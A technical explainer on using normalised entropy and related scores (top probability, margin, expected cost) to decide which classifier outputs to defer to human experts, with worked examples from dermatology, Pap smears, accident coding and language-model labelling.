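# Normalised entropy as a confidence score for classifiers, and deferring uncertain cases to human experts

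## Classifiers, class probabilities and handing cases to people

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It might assign a photograph of a mole to a diagnosis, a scanned mark to a letter of the alphabet, or an online post to "acceptable" or "hate speech". Most modern classifiers learn the task from labelled examples, and most give each class a probability. These class probabilities sum to 1, and the more evenly they are spread across the classes, the less certain the classification is. Normalised entropy measures this spread on a scale from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 1, when every class is equally likely.

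An organisation that needs to keep mistakes rare can use this score to divide the work. The classifier decides the cases on which it is nearly certain, and a human expert decides the rest. Passing a case to the expert is called deferral. How much deferral helps depends on how well the score identifies the classifier's mistakes and how well the experts handle the deferred cases.

### From raw scores to class probabilities

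A classifier might sort photographs of skin lesions into five types: melanoma, common mole, basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer), benign keratosis (a harmless scaly growth) and dermatofibroma (a harmless firm lump). If it is a neural network, it passes the pixels through many layers of arithmetic to produce a raw score, called a logit, for each type. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, and they have no fixed total.

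The softmax function converts them in two steps. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every number positive, and then divides each result by the sum of them all. For K classes with raw scores z₁ to z_K, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives the standard formula for the probability of class i:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here are invented scores for two photographs.

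| Lesion type | Photo A: raw score | Photo A: probability | Photo B: raw score | Photo B: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 3.0 | 0.64 | 1.0 | 0.29 |
| Common mole | 2.0 | 0.23 | 0.8 | 0.23 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| Benign keratosis | 0.0 | 0.03 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Dermatofibroma | −1.0 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.13 |

The classifier labels both photographs "melanoma" and ranks the five types in the same order, but the gaps between the raw scores differ. Softmax probabilities depend only on these gaps, since adding the same amount to all five scores doesn't change the probabilities. A gap of 1 makes one class 2.7 times as probable as the next, while a gap of 0.2 makes it only 1.2 times as probable. A dermatologist who has time to check only one photograph should check photo B.

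Softmax probabilities always add up to 1 across the listed classes, so an image of a sixth type of lesion, or of no lesion at all, still receives probabilities for the five listed types. Softmax also doesn't ensure that answers given a probability of 64% are correct 64% of the time. This property is called calibration, and achieving it usually takes separate work.

### Why a person should decide some cases

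An ordinary classifier always gives an answer, even when it has little basis for one. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of classifiers that can decline to answer, distinguishes two situations in which declining makes sense. The first is ambiguity, where the available data do not separate the classes, as when an early melanoma and an unusual mole look the same in photographs, or where the model is too simple to capture the true boundary between them. More training examples of the same kind often do not fix this. The second is novelty, where the case is unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because a sensor has broken or the population has changed. A score computed from the class probabilities is suited to detecting ambiguity but is much less dependable for novelty, because of the thumb problem.

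On hard cases, a person can use information that the classifier lacks. A doctor, for example, can order another test or read the patient's history. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, allow for experts who have information that privacy rules keep from the model. People and AI systems also tend to make uncorrelated errors, according to *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), which draws on earlier studies, so one may easily handle a case that the other gets wrong. Because this is only a tendency, anyone relying on it should check that it holds for their own cases.

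Handing over only the uncertain cases also saves experts' time. The great majority of cervical screening slides are negative, as Albzour and Lam (2026) point out in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, and a specialist's attention is most useful on the small fraction that are not. Online platforms face a similar imbalance. Mozannar and Sontag note that Facebook and others let an algorithm remove easily recognised violations while human moderators screen the rest.

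### The deferral pipeline

For each new case, the classifier computes the class probabilities and proposes the most probable class. A formula turns the probabilities into a confidence score, where higher means more certain. If the score reaches a cut-off that the system's operators fixed beforehand, the proposal becomes the decision. Otherwise, the system sends the case to an expert, who decides it.

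Four quantities describe how such a system performs. *Coverage* is the share of all cases that the classifier decides alone, and the *deferral rate* is the remaining share, 1 minus coverage. *Retained accuracy* is the classifier's accuracy on the cases it keeps. *System accuracy* is accuracy over all cases, whoever decided them:

system accuracy = coverage × retained accuracy + deferral rate × experts' accuracy on the deferred cases

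The table below lists ten invented cases in order of confidence. The last two columns give the coverage and the error rate on the cases kept if the cut-off is just below the case in that row.

| Case | Confidence | Classifier's answer | Coverage | Error rate on kept cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.95 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.91 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.88 | right | 40% | 0% |
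| 5 | 0.80 | right | 50% | 0% |
| 6 | 0.74 | wrong | 60% | 16.7% |
| 7 | 0.66 | right | 70% | 14.3% |
| 8 | 0.52 | right | 80% | 12.5% |
| 9 | 0.41 | wrong | 90% | 22.2% |
| 10 | 0.30 | wrong | 100% | 30.0% |

On its own, the classifier gets seven of the ten cases right. With a cut-off of 0.60, it keeps cases 1 to 7 and defers the other three, so coverage is 70% and retained accuracy is six out of seven, or 86%. Case 6 is a confident error whose score clears the cut-off, so no expert sees it.

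System accuracy is still unknown because it depends on the expert. If the expert gets all three deferred cases right, it rises to 90%. If the expert gets only one right, it is 70%, the same as for the classifier alone, which would have got case 8 right anyway. Retained accuracy is 86% either way, so reporting it alone doesn't show whether deferral improved the decisions people received. Some analyses simply assume how accurate the expert is. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, treat reviewers as perfect, which guarantees that extra review never lowers accuracy. This keeps the mathematics simple, but it is a generous assumption because the deferred cases are selected for being hard.

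Retained accuracy also means little without the coverage beside it. A system can reach zero errors by deferring everything.

### The risk-coverage curve and the area under it

A single cut-off gives only one pair of numbers, so researchers judge the score by moving the cut-off through its whole range and plotting the error rate on kept cases (the "risk") against coverage. This plot is called the risk-coverage curve. For the ten cases, the risk is zero from the point where the classifier keeps only its surest answer up to 50% coverage. Case 6 is a mistake, which raises the risk to 16.7%. The next two answers are correct, so the risk falls to 12.5%. It then rises to 30% at full coverage, where the classifier defers nothing.

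The quality of a curve depends only on how the score orders the cases. An ideal score would rank every wrong answer below every right one. Squaring all ten confidences in the table would change the cut-off needed but not the curve. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) makes this point in defence of softmax outputs. Other researchers had criticised these outputs as poor probabilities, but a coherent ranking is enough for choosing which cases to defer.

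*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) reports a larger test. It ranked 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-100, a standard test set with 100 classes, by the probability the network gave its top class. The error rate was about 29% on all the photographs and about 6% on the half with the highest probabilities, so the other half contained about 2,600 of the 2,900 mistakes. The score worked well but could be improved, since a perfect ranking would have left no errors in the top 71%.

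The same paper proposed the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, as a summary of ranking quality. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets it as the average of the error rates at evenly spaced coverages. For the ten cases, adding up the last column of the table and dividing by ten gives an AURC of 0.096. Lower is better. A random order would on average give a flat line at the overall error rate, and so an AURC of 0.30. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses this line as its baseline. Even the best possible order, with the three errors last, scores 0.065, because those errors still raise the error rate at the highest coverages. Geifman and colleagues subtract this unavoidable part and call the remainder, here 0.031, the excess AURC.

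In Albzour and Lam's work on Pap smears, two classifiers with similar accuracy differed much more in AURC. They trained two neural networks to label 917 images of cervical cells as normal or abnormal, then compared the better network with an ensemble that averaged the class probabilities of both. Accuracy was 96.6% for the single network and 97.3% for the ensemble, a difference that was not statistically significant. The ensemble's AURC was half the single network's (0.0022 against 0.0045), and it was lower in each of the five rounds of testing. The single network made its first error once coverage passed 18.3%, while the ensemble made its first at 72.8%. That is a large gap, but each figure depends on where a single image ranks by confidence. The halved AURC is stronger evidence, though it comes from a small data set.

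The ensemble ranked cases better than the single network, but its probabilities were less well calibrated. It also missed 14 abnormal images, while the single network missed 10. AURC gives false alarms and missed cancer precursors the same weight, which a clinic would not do.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) raises a deeper objection to AURC, arguing that it gives far too much weight to errors at the confident end. Suppose, in the ten-case example, that the mistake at case 6 moves to case 1, so that the errors are now cases 1, 9 and 10. AURC jumps from 0.096 to 0.324, which is worse than random, although two of the three errors are still the two least confident cases. The error rate's denominator is the number of cases kept, so a mistake on the first case gives an error rate of 100% and keeps inflating the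 average for many steps afterwards.

Traub and colleagues instead divide the number of undetected errors by all cases, not just the kept ones. Averaged in the same way, this gives 0.08 for the original order, 0.13 for the altered one and 0.165 for a random one, so the altered order scores worse than the original, as it should, but still better than chance. They call the new measure AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. When they compared 13 confidence scores on six data sets, switching from AURC to AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of the scores on five. AURC remains the most common summary in the literature. A small difference in AURC between two scores may be caused by a few confident errors, so it is worth looking at the curves before preferring one score.

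### Origins

Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, designed a reader for smudged or noisy print that had one channel for each character and another for rejection, and sought the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. Engineers came to call this the reject option, and Chow's 1970 paper on when to reject is still a standard reference. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name "selective classification" and studied the trade-off between risk and coverage in general. Neural networks with a reject option already existed by then, but Geifman and El-Yaniv brought the approach to deep networks in 2017. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, keeping the 60% of cases with the highest top probability gave an error rate of 10%, while a more elaborate score, based on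 running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off, gave more than 20%.

All of this work considered the classifier in isolation. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) introduced learning to defer, which trains the model to take account of the expert's strengths and weaknesses. Its example is a melanoma without pigment, which the classifier is bad at recognising. A score based on confidence would send the case to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising it, the classifier should keep it. Mozannar and Sontag extended the method to many classes, and *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) corrected its estimates of how likely the expert is to be right. These methods need a record of expert decisions to learn from, whereas entropy needs only the class probabilities but ignores who will receive the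 case. Madras and colleagues proved that if the expert's expected loss is the same on every case, their objective is equivalent to that of the older approach, given a suitable penalty for deferring.

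## Computing normalised entropy

Normalised entropy takes a line or two of code to compute. Mistakes usually come from a badly chosen list of classes, the way the probabilities were produced, or reading the result as the chance that the classifier is right.

### The formula

The Shannon entropy of K class probabilities p₁ to p_K is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

Claude Shannon introduced this measure in 1948 to study communication. The quantity −log p measures how surprising an outcome of probability p is. It is 0 when the outcome is certain and grows as the outcome becomes less likely. H is the average surprise, with each class weighted by its probability. If one class has all the probability, H is 0.

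H is largest when all the classes are equally likely. Each probability is then 1/K, each class contributes (1/K) log K, and the K contributions add up to log K. A short proof shows that no other set of probabilities gives more. With natural logarithms, log x is never greater than x − 1, and the two are equal only when x is 1. Therefore, summing over the m classes whose probability is above zero,

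$$H - \log K = \sum p_i \log \frac{1}{K p_i} \;\le\; \sum p_i\left(\frac{1}{K p_i} - 1\right) = \frac{m}{K} - 1 \;\le\; 0$$

Both steps are equalities only if every class has probability 1/K.

Dividing H by its maximum gives a score between 0 and 1, and subtracting that from 1 makes higher values mean more certain:

$$\text{normalised entropy} = \frac{H}{\log K} \qquad\qquad \text{entropy confidence} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log K}$$

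Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2025), in *MedBayes-Lite*, use entropy confidence to decide which answers of clinical language models need human review.

Here is the calculation for five classes with probabilities 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, using natural logarithms.

| Probability p | Surprise, −log p | Contribution, −p log p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| 0.04 | 3.219 | 0.129 |
| 0.03 | 3.507 | 0.105 |
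| 0.02 | 3.912 | 0.078 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 0.046 |
| Total | | 0.453 |

The maximum entropy for five classes is log 5, or 1.609. Normalised entropy is therefore 0.453 / 1.609 = 0.28, and entropy confidence is 0.72. The four unlikely classes together have a tenth of the probability but contribute almost four-fifths of the entropy.

The base of the logarithm makes no difference as long as H and log K use the same one, because changing the base multiplies both by the same factor. In this example, computing H with base-2 logarithms and then dividing by the natural logarithm of 5 gives an entropy confidence of 0.59 instead of 0.72.

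A class with zero probability adds nothing to the entropy, because p log p approaches 0 as p does. Code needs to handle this case separately, since the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity and multiplying it by 0 gives an error value. Some programs replace zeros with a tiny positive number. The Cleanlab library used to offer this option but now advises against it because it slightly changes the results. Its code instead uses a function that returns 0 for these terms.

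### Why the score is not the chance of being right

In the worked example, the classifier gives its answer a 90% probability, but the entropy confidence is 0.72. Only the 90% estimates the chance that the answer is right, and it is reliable only if the classifier is well calibrated. With five classes, an entropy confidence of 0.90 requires a top probability of about 96% or 97%, depending on how the remaining probability is spread over the other four classes. Setting the cut-off at 0.90 to accept answers with a 90% chance of being right will therefore defer many more cases than intended.

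Entropy confidence can also be too high. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, the first two classes are equally likely, yet entropy confidence is 0.57 because the other three are ruled out. Photo A in the earlier skin-lesion example scores only 0.38, despite a top probability of 64%, because some probability remains on all five lesion types.

### The effect of the number of classes

For a classifier with a fixed list of classes, log K is constant, so dividing entropy by it does not change the order of the cases. The risk-coverage curve and the least certain 10% of cases therefore stay the same. The benefit of dividing is that the score has a fixed scale from 0 to 1.

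The same score can describe very different situations when the number of classes differs between tasks. The table shows entropy confidence for two patterns of probability. In the first, two classes have 50% each. In the second, one class has 90% and the others share the remaining 10% equally.

| Number of classes | 50/50 between two classes | 90% on one class, the rest spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
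| 2 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

With two classes, a 50/50 split means that the classifier cannot tell which is more likely. With 100 classes, a 50/50 split between two of them scores higher because the classifier has ruled out the other 98. But a patient who needs one correct diagnosis is no better off, since the answer still has only a 50% chance of being right. A cut-off of 0.7 rejects the 50/50 split when there are ten classes or fewer and accepts it when there are 11 or more. With 41 or more classes, the split scores higher than the 90% answer in the last column.

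The score of a 50/50 split between two classes is 1 − log 2 / log K, which rises with the number of classes, K. A cut-off chosen for one task should therefore not be reused for a task with a different number of classes. A cut-off above the 50/50 score rules out such splits.

### Near-duplicate and unused classes

The list of classes affects the score even when the classifier's ability to tell the conditions apart stays the same. Suppose a skin-lesion list contains both "common mole" and "benign mole", and the classifier gives them 45% each, with 5%, 3% and 2% on three other types. Entropy confidence is 0.35, which would probably send the case to a dermatologist. If the two labels mean the same thing in practice, the referral wastes the dermatologist's time. Merging them leaves four classes with 90%, 5%, 3% and 2%, and the score rises to 0.69.

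The remedy is to add up the probabilities of classes that lead to the same action before computing the entropy. Classes that lead to different actions should stay separate, because doubt between them affects which action to take.

Unused classes have the opposite effect. If the list in the worked example also included five lesion types that never occur at this clinic, and the classifier gave each zero probability, H would still be 0.453. But log K would rise from log 5 to log 10, and entropy confidence from 0.72 to 0.80, although nothing about the case had changed. This can easily happen by accident. Cleanlab's code, for example, takes K from the number of columns in the probability table, so an empty column counts as a class. K should be the number of classes that can really occur, and the cut-off needs to be set again whenever the list changes.

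### Using the score across several fields

Normalised entropy is common outside medicine. *Forest tree species classification and entropy-derived uncertainty mapping using extreme gradient boosting* (2025), for instance, computes it for every pixel of a satellite image to map where the predicted tree species are uncertain.

Smetana, Neece and Khazanovich (2026), in *AISA*, use normalised entropy to combine classifiers with different numbers of classes. They trained small neural networks to read workplace accident reports and assign standard codes for the event (49 codes), the source of the injury (79), its nature (41) and the part of the body (46). The maximum entropy differs between these fields, so they computed entropy confidence for each field and averaged the four scores. The average was meant to indicate how much usable information a report contains. They set a field's score to 0 whenever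 the network chose "nonclassifiable", because confidence that a report can't be coded doesn't indicate that it contains usable information.

On 15,439 test reports from the same database as the training data, the networks chose the right code 69% to 84% of the time, depending on the field, and the average score was 0.81. A score of 0.81 indicates less confidence than it seems to, because in these four fields a network that split its probability evenly between two codes would score between 0.81 and 0.84.

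The researchers then tried 1,197 reports of fatal accidents from another database. The training data had contained no deaths. The average score was again 0.81, but the scores for the separate fields had moved a long way:

| Field | Average score, familiar reports | Average score, fatal accidents | Agreement with a human, fatal accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 0.82 | 0.98 | 54% |
| Source | 0.78 | 0.99 | 62% |
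| Nature | 0.85 | 0.46 | 60% |
| Part of body | 0.80 | 0.82 | 69% |

The last column compares the networks with labels that one researcher gave to 100 of the reports before seeing any predictions. For event and source, the networks were almost completely certain and often disagreed with the researcher. The score for nature fell because many predictions were "nonclassifiable" and so counted as 0, and this drop hid the rise in the other fields. When scores are averaged over several fields, it therefore helps to look at each field separately too. Smetana and colleagues conclude that their combined score "primarily measures softmax saturation instead of true input quality", which means it mostly shows how close the probability of one class is to 1. The gap between near-total certainty and 54% agreement is too large to blame on the small sample of 100 labels from one person.

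### Getting class probabilities from a language model

A language model produces text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, instead of giving one probability per class. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and only a few of those tokens are valid labels.

Suppose a model has to label a document as supporting a claim, refuting it or neutral. At the point where the label should come, it might give 36% probability to "supports", 3% to "refutes" and 1% to "neutral". The other 60% goes to tokens such as "The", which would begin a full sentence. To get class probabilities, we keep only the three labels and divide each by their total of 40%. This gives 90%, 7.5% and 2.5%, with an entropy confidence of 0.65. The raw 36% understates the model's confidence in "supports" because most of the probability went to tokens that aren't labels.

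*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) does this for the same three labels by applying softmax to only their raw scores, which gives identical results. It then uses the entropy without dividing by log 3.

Many commercial models return probabilities for only the most probable tokens. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which studies when an automated content moderator should pass a post to a person, requests the top 20. It keeps the tokens that stand for valid labels, adds up the probabilities of those that stand for the same label, and computes entropy confidence from the totals. A label outside the top 20 is given a probability of zero, which rarely matters because its actual probability is usually tiny.

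When a label is several tokens long, its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so "basal cell carcinoma" tends to get a lower value than "melanoma" because it is longer. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) describes several corrections. One divides the logarithm of the product by the number of tokens. Another, the probability tree, rescales the probabilities at every step so that the tokens that could still lead to a valid label sum to 1. If only one label on the list starts with "basal", each token after it gets a probability of 1, and the extra length doesn't lower the label's probability. The simplest solution is to give each class a one-token code, such as a letter, and ask the model to answer with that.

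*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) tested whether rescaling over the valid labels helps to separate right answers from wrong ones. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table averages the results over four classification tasks: yes/no questions about a passage, news topics, common-sense questions and sentence completion.

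| Model | AUROC, raw probability | AUROC, rescaled probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.82 | 0.82 |

For the two Gemma models, the raw probability was almost useless and rescaling made it informative. Rescaling changed almost nothing for GLM-4-9B, perhaps because that model already put nearly all its probability on valid labels. A few scores fell slightly, such as Qwen3-30B's from 0.80 to 0.78 on the yes/no questions, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent. Rescaling is still a sensible default because it takes almost no computation and sometimes helps enormously. The experiment used the rescaled probability of the chosen label rather than entropy, so it supports rescaling but does not show which score to compute afterwards.

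If a service doesn't reveal token probabilities, the alternative is to ask the model the same question many times, with random sampling switched on, and count the answers. If 16 of 20 answers are "supports", 3 are "refutes" and 1 is "neutral", the class probabilities are 80%, 15% and 5%. This method also suits models that reason in writing before they answer, because each attempt can follow a different line of reasoning.

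Small samples give coarse scores. With five classes and five answers, one answer that differs from the other four lowers entropy confidence from 1 to 0.69, and no value in between is possible. A cut-off of 0.7 would therefore accept only unanimous answers.

Dividing by the logarithm of the number of classes also overstates confidence when there are fewer answers than classes. Five answers can name at most five of 100 classes, so their entropy can't exceed log 5. Even if all five answers differ, dividing by log 100 gives an entropy confidence of 0.65. *Optical Computing with Spectrally Multiplexed Features in Complex Media* (2025), which counts votes from different wavelengths of light, avoids this by dividing by the logarithm of the number of votes or the number of classes, whichever is smaller. The five conflicting answers then get a confidence of 0.

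Asking a model several times to state its confidence also costs more. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found that, with Qwen3-32B, it cost 6.8 times as much as asking once for the label alone.

### Similar names for opposite scales

Cleanlab's "normalized entropy" is higher when the model is less certain, as in the definition above. Other fields use similar names for measures that are higher when the classification is more certain. Latent class analysis, a statistical method for finding hidden groups in data, uses a measure called relative entropy, often shortened to "entropy". According to *A systematic review of latent class analysis in psychology*, a value of 0 means the classification is no better than random guessing, so higher is better. This measure also describes a whole sample, not a single case. The "entropy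 score" that Tornetta (2021) proposes in *Entropy methods for the confidence assessment of probabilistic classification models* likewise averages entropy confidence over many cases, and is intended for choosing between otherwise equally good classifiers.

"Normalised relative entropy" is easily mistaken for normalised entropy, but its scale runs the other way. Mori, Zaharia and colleagues (2025) use it in *Recognising, quantifying and accounting for classification uncertainty in type 2 diabetes subtypes*, where 0 means complete uncertainty and 1 means complete certainty. It is "relative" because it compares a patient's class probabilities with an even split. The formula is identical to that of entropy confidence. A hospital that read it as normalised entropy would send its clearest cases to the experts and leave the doubtful ones to the classifier.

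The study covered 859 people in Germany who had recently developed type 2 diabetes. An existing method assigns each patient to the closest of four typical profiles, using age, body mass index and three measures related to blood sugar and insulin. Mori and colleagues converted the distances to the four profiles into class probabilities, giving closer profiles higher probabilities. A patient with a 97% probability for one subtype had a confidence score of 0.87, one with 51% scored 0.15, and one with 34% scored 0.02. Half the patients scored below 0.13.

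Mori and colleagues used the score as a weight in a statistical model that predicted each patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease from their subtype, not to defer anyone. Patients who clearly fitted their subtype counted for more. Weighting raised the share of the variation in risk explained by the subtypes from 17.4% to 31.5%. This does not mean that the classification became more accurate. Giving less weight to people who fit no subtype well naturally makes the subtypes look more distinct, and the risk figures were themselves predictions from measurements at the first visit, not records of later illness. Mori and colleagues acknowledge that the weighted results describe the typical profiles better but the actual patients less well. They advise against dividing the score into categories and consider it more useful for comparing patients than as an absolute value.

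Their results also show how much the apparent certainty of a classification depends on the method that produces the probabilities. In an earlier study of Japanese patients, which used a machine-learning model, 14% were "undecidable", meaning that no subtype had a probability of at least 60%. Under the same rule, 72% of the German patients were undecidable when the probabilities were calculated from distances. The patients differed too, so the method may not account for the whole gap. But Mori and colleagues note that other ways of turning the same distances into probabilities, including softmax, could have made the classifications look more certain.

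## Entropy compared with top probability and margin

Two simpler scores use the same class probabilities as entropy but need no logarithms. The top probability is the probability of the classifier's first-ranked class. The margin is the top probability minus the second-highest probability. If the probabilities are right and all mistakes are equally bad, no policy, including deferring by entropy, can do better than deferring the cases with the lowest top probability. On real classifiers, the three scores often perform almost identically.

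### Chow's rule

The policy of deferring the lowest top probabilities is known as Chow's rule, after Chow's second paper on the subject, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The proof takes only a few lines. If a classifier gives its first choice a probability of 70%, and this figure is right, the chance of a mistake is 30%. Any other answer would be more likely to be wrong. The expected number of mistakes among the cases it keeps is therefore

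$$\text{expected mistakes} = \sum_{\text{kept cases}} (1 - \text{top probability})$$

Suppose an organisation can defer a fixed number of cases, and it keeps one with a top probability of 60% while deferring one with 80%. Swapping the two lowers the expected number of mistakes by 0.2 without changing the number of deferrals. Such a swap helps whenever a kept case has a lower top probability than a deferred one, so the best selection defers the cases with the lowest top probabilities. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) uses the same kind of exchange to prove this rule for two classes.

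The rule also works when each deferral has a cost, rather than the number of deferrals having a fixed limit. If a deferral costs a fraction c of what a mistake costs, the classifier should keep a case when the chance of a mistake is below c. With c at 0.2, it keeps every case with a top probability above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 then lead to the same decision.

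The proof assumes that the probabilities are right for each case, a condition that *Knowing When to Answer* (2026) calls sample-level calibration. Ordinary calibration is a weaker condition because it only requires probabilities to be right on average. For example, a classifier could give a group of answers a probability of 80% and be right on all of one half and 60% of the other. The group is well calibrated, but a score that separated the two halves would choose cases better than the top probability does. Entropy might separate them, but it isn't guaranteed to.

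### How entropy changes the order

The table compares two cases with five possible classes.

| | Class probabilities | Top probability | Margin | Entropy confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Case B | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.57 |

Ranking by entropy defers case A first, although the classifier is more likely to be wrong about case B. Suppose a clinic has 100 cases like A and 100 like B, and its experts have time to review 100 of them. If the clinic defers by entropy, the classifier keeps the B cases and makes about 50 mistakes. If the clinic defers by top probability or margin, the classifier keeps the A cases and makes about 40.

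Entropy ranks A lower because A's remaining probability is spread over four classes, but that spread does not affect whether the first choice is right. The next table shows how much the spread can change the score with five classes.

| Top probability | Normalised entropy if one other class has the rest | Normalised entropy if four classes share the rest equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
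| 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

At a top probability of 0.6, normalised entropy can lie anywhere from 0.42 to 0.76. The range is much narrower for confident answers. A case at 0.9 always has lower entropy than a case at 0.8, so both scores rank that pair the same way. Most differences in ranking involve cases that are doubtful on either score. Rankings can differ more when there are many classes. As the previous section showed, with 1,000 classes a 50/50 split can have lower entropy than a 90% answer.

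The last column comes from Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. If e is the chance of a mistake, meaning 1 minus the top probability, then

$$H \le -e\log e - (1-e)\log(1-e) + e\log(K-1)$$

The two sides are equal when the other classes share the remaining probability equally. The inequality can also be solved for the smallest chance of a mistake at a given entropy. The largest chance of a mistake is half the entropy, measured with base-2 logarithms. For five classes and an entropy confidence of 0.57, the chance of a mistake can be anywhere from 17% to 50%. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, studied limits of this kind and how rejecting cases affects them.

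Ranking by margin can also differ from the best order. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, compares an image with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 to one with 0.55, 0.23 and 0.22. The second has the wider margin, 0.32 against 0.21, but the first is more likely to be right. A wide margin means only that the runner-up is well behind, and the other classes together may still have much of the probability.

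With two classes, all three scores rank cases in the same order. If the top probability is p, the other class has probability 1 − p and the margin is 2p − 1, so the margin rises with p. Entropy falls steadily as p goes from 0.5 to 1. A case with a top probability of 0.90 has a margin of 0.80 and an entropy confidence of 0.53. The choice of score therefore changes only the number used as the cut-off.

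### When mistakes differ in cost

Chow's rule is a special case of a broader rule that Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) state in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*. The broader rule works with any measure of loss and defers a case when the classifier's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of asking the expert. If every mistake counts as a loss of 1 and the expert is equally reliable on all cases, this rule ranks cases in the same order as the top probability.

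Medical mistakes are rarely equally harmful. Suppose that missing a melanoma has a cost of 100, wrongly calling a harmless lesion melanoma has a cost of 5, and confusing two harmless types has a cost of 1. The expected cost of an answer is the sum of each possible mistake's cost multiplied by its probability. Here are two photographs, each with only two plausible lesion types out of five.

| | Photo C: 90% common mole, 10% melanoma | Photo D: 55% common mole, 45% benign keratosis |
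|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Margin | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Entropy confidence | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Expected cost of answering "common mole" | 10 | 0.45 |
| Lowest expected cost of any answer | 4.5 | 0.45 |

All three scores rank photo D first for referral to the dermatologist. But the worst outcome for photo D is confusing two harmless conditions, while photo C has a 10% chance of being a cancer. Even if the classifier gave the safer answer of "melanoma" for photo C, the expected cost would be 0.90 × 5 = 4.5, ten times that of photo D. When costs differ this much, expected cost should replace all three scores.

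Expected cost also depends heavily on small probabilities. If the true chance of melanoma in photo C were 2% instead of 10%, the expected cost of answering "common mole" would fall from 10 to 2. The probabilities of unlikely but dangerous classes therefore need checking as well as the top probability.

### When entropy is the right measure

Entropy is the expected loss under logarithmic scoring. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the true class, and is the same as the "surprise" described earlier. Someone who wanted to minimise this loss would therefore defer the cases with the highest entropy.

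This too assumes that the probabilities are right. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) analyses Chow's rule under logarithmic loss. When the classifier's probabilities differ from the true ones, the expected loss includes an extra amount for the gap between them, which can't be determined from the classifier's own entropy.

Logarithmic scoring makes sense when people use the whole set of probabilities, such as when a doctor weighs five possible diagnoses before choosing tests. It makes less sense when the system issues a single label, because a wrong label is equally wrong however the other probabilities were spread.

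Entropy may also help when an answer can be partly right, as in multi-label classification, where each case can have several labels at once, such as diabetes and hypertension. With L possible labels there are 2^L combinations, and the classifier gives each one a probability. *Using entropy as a measure of acceptance for multi-label classification* (Park and Simoff, 2015) was an early test of normalised entropy for this task. Park and Simoff tried three classification methods on several data sets and found that accuracy mostly rose as they lowered the maximum entropy they accepted.

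That result shows that normalised entropy is informative, but not that it is better than simpler scores. Park and Read (2022), in *Estimating Multi-label Accuracy using Labelset Distributions*, compared these scores on six data sets of music, images, text, biology and medicine. They measured how closely each score's ranking of the cases matched the ranking by actual accuracy. The table shows how much this match changed, on a transformed correlation scale, when entropy or margin replaced the top probability.

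| How accuracy was measured | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match: every label must be right | +0.008 | −0.058 |
| Hamming similarity: the share of labels that are right | +0.017 | −0.073 |
| Jaccard similarity: labels in both the true and predicted sets, divided by labels in either | +0.050 | −0.070 |

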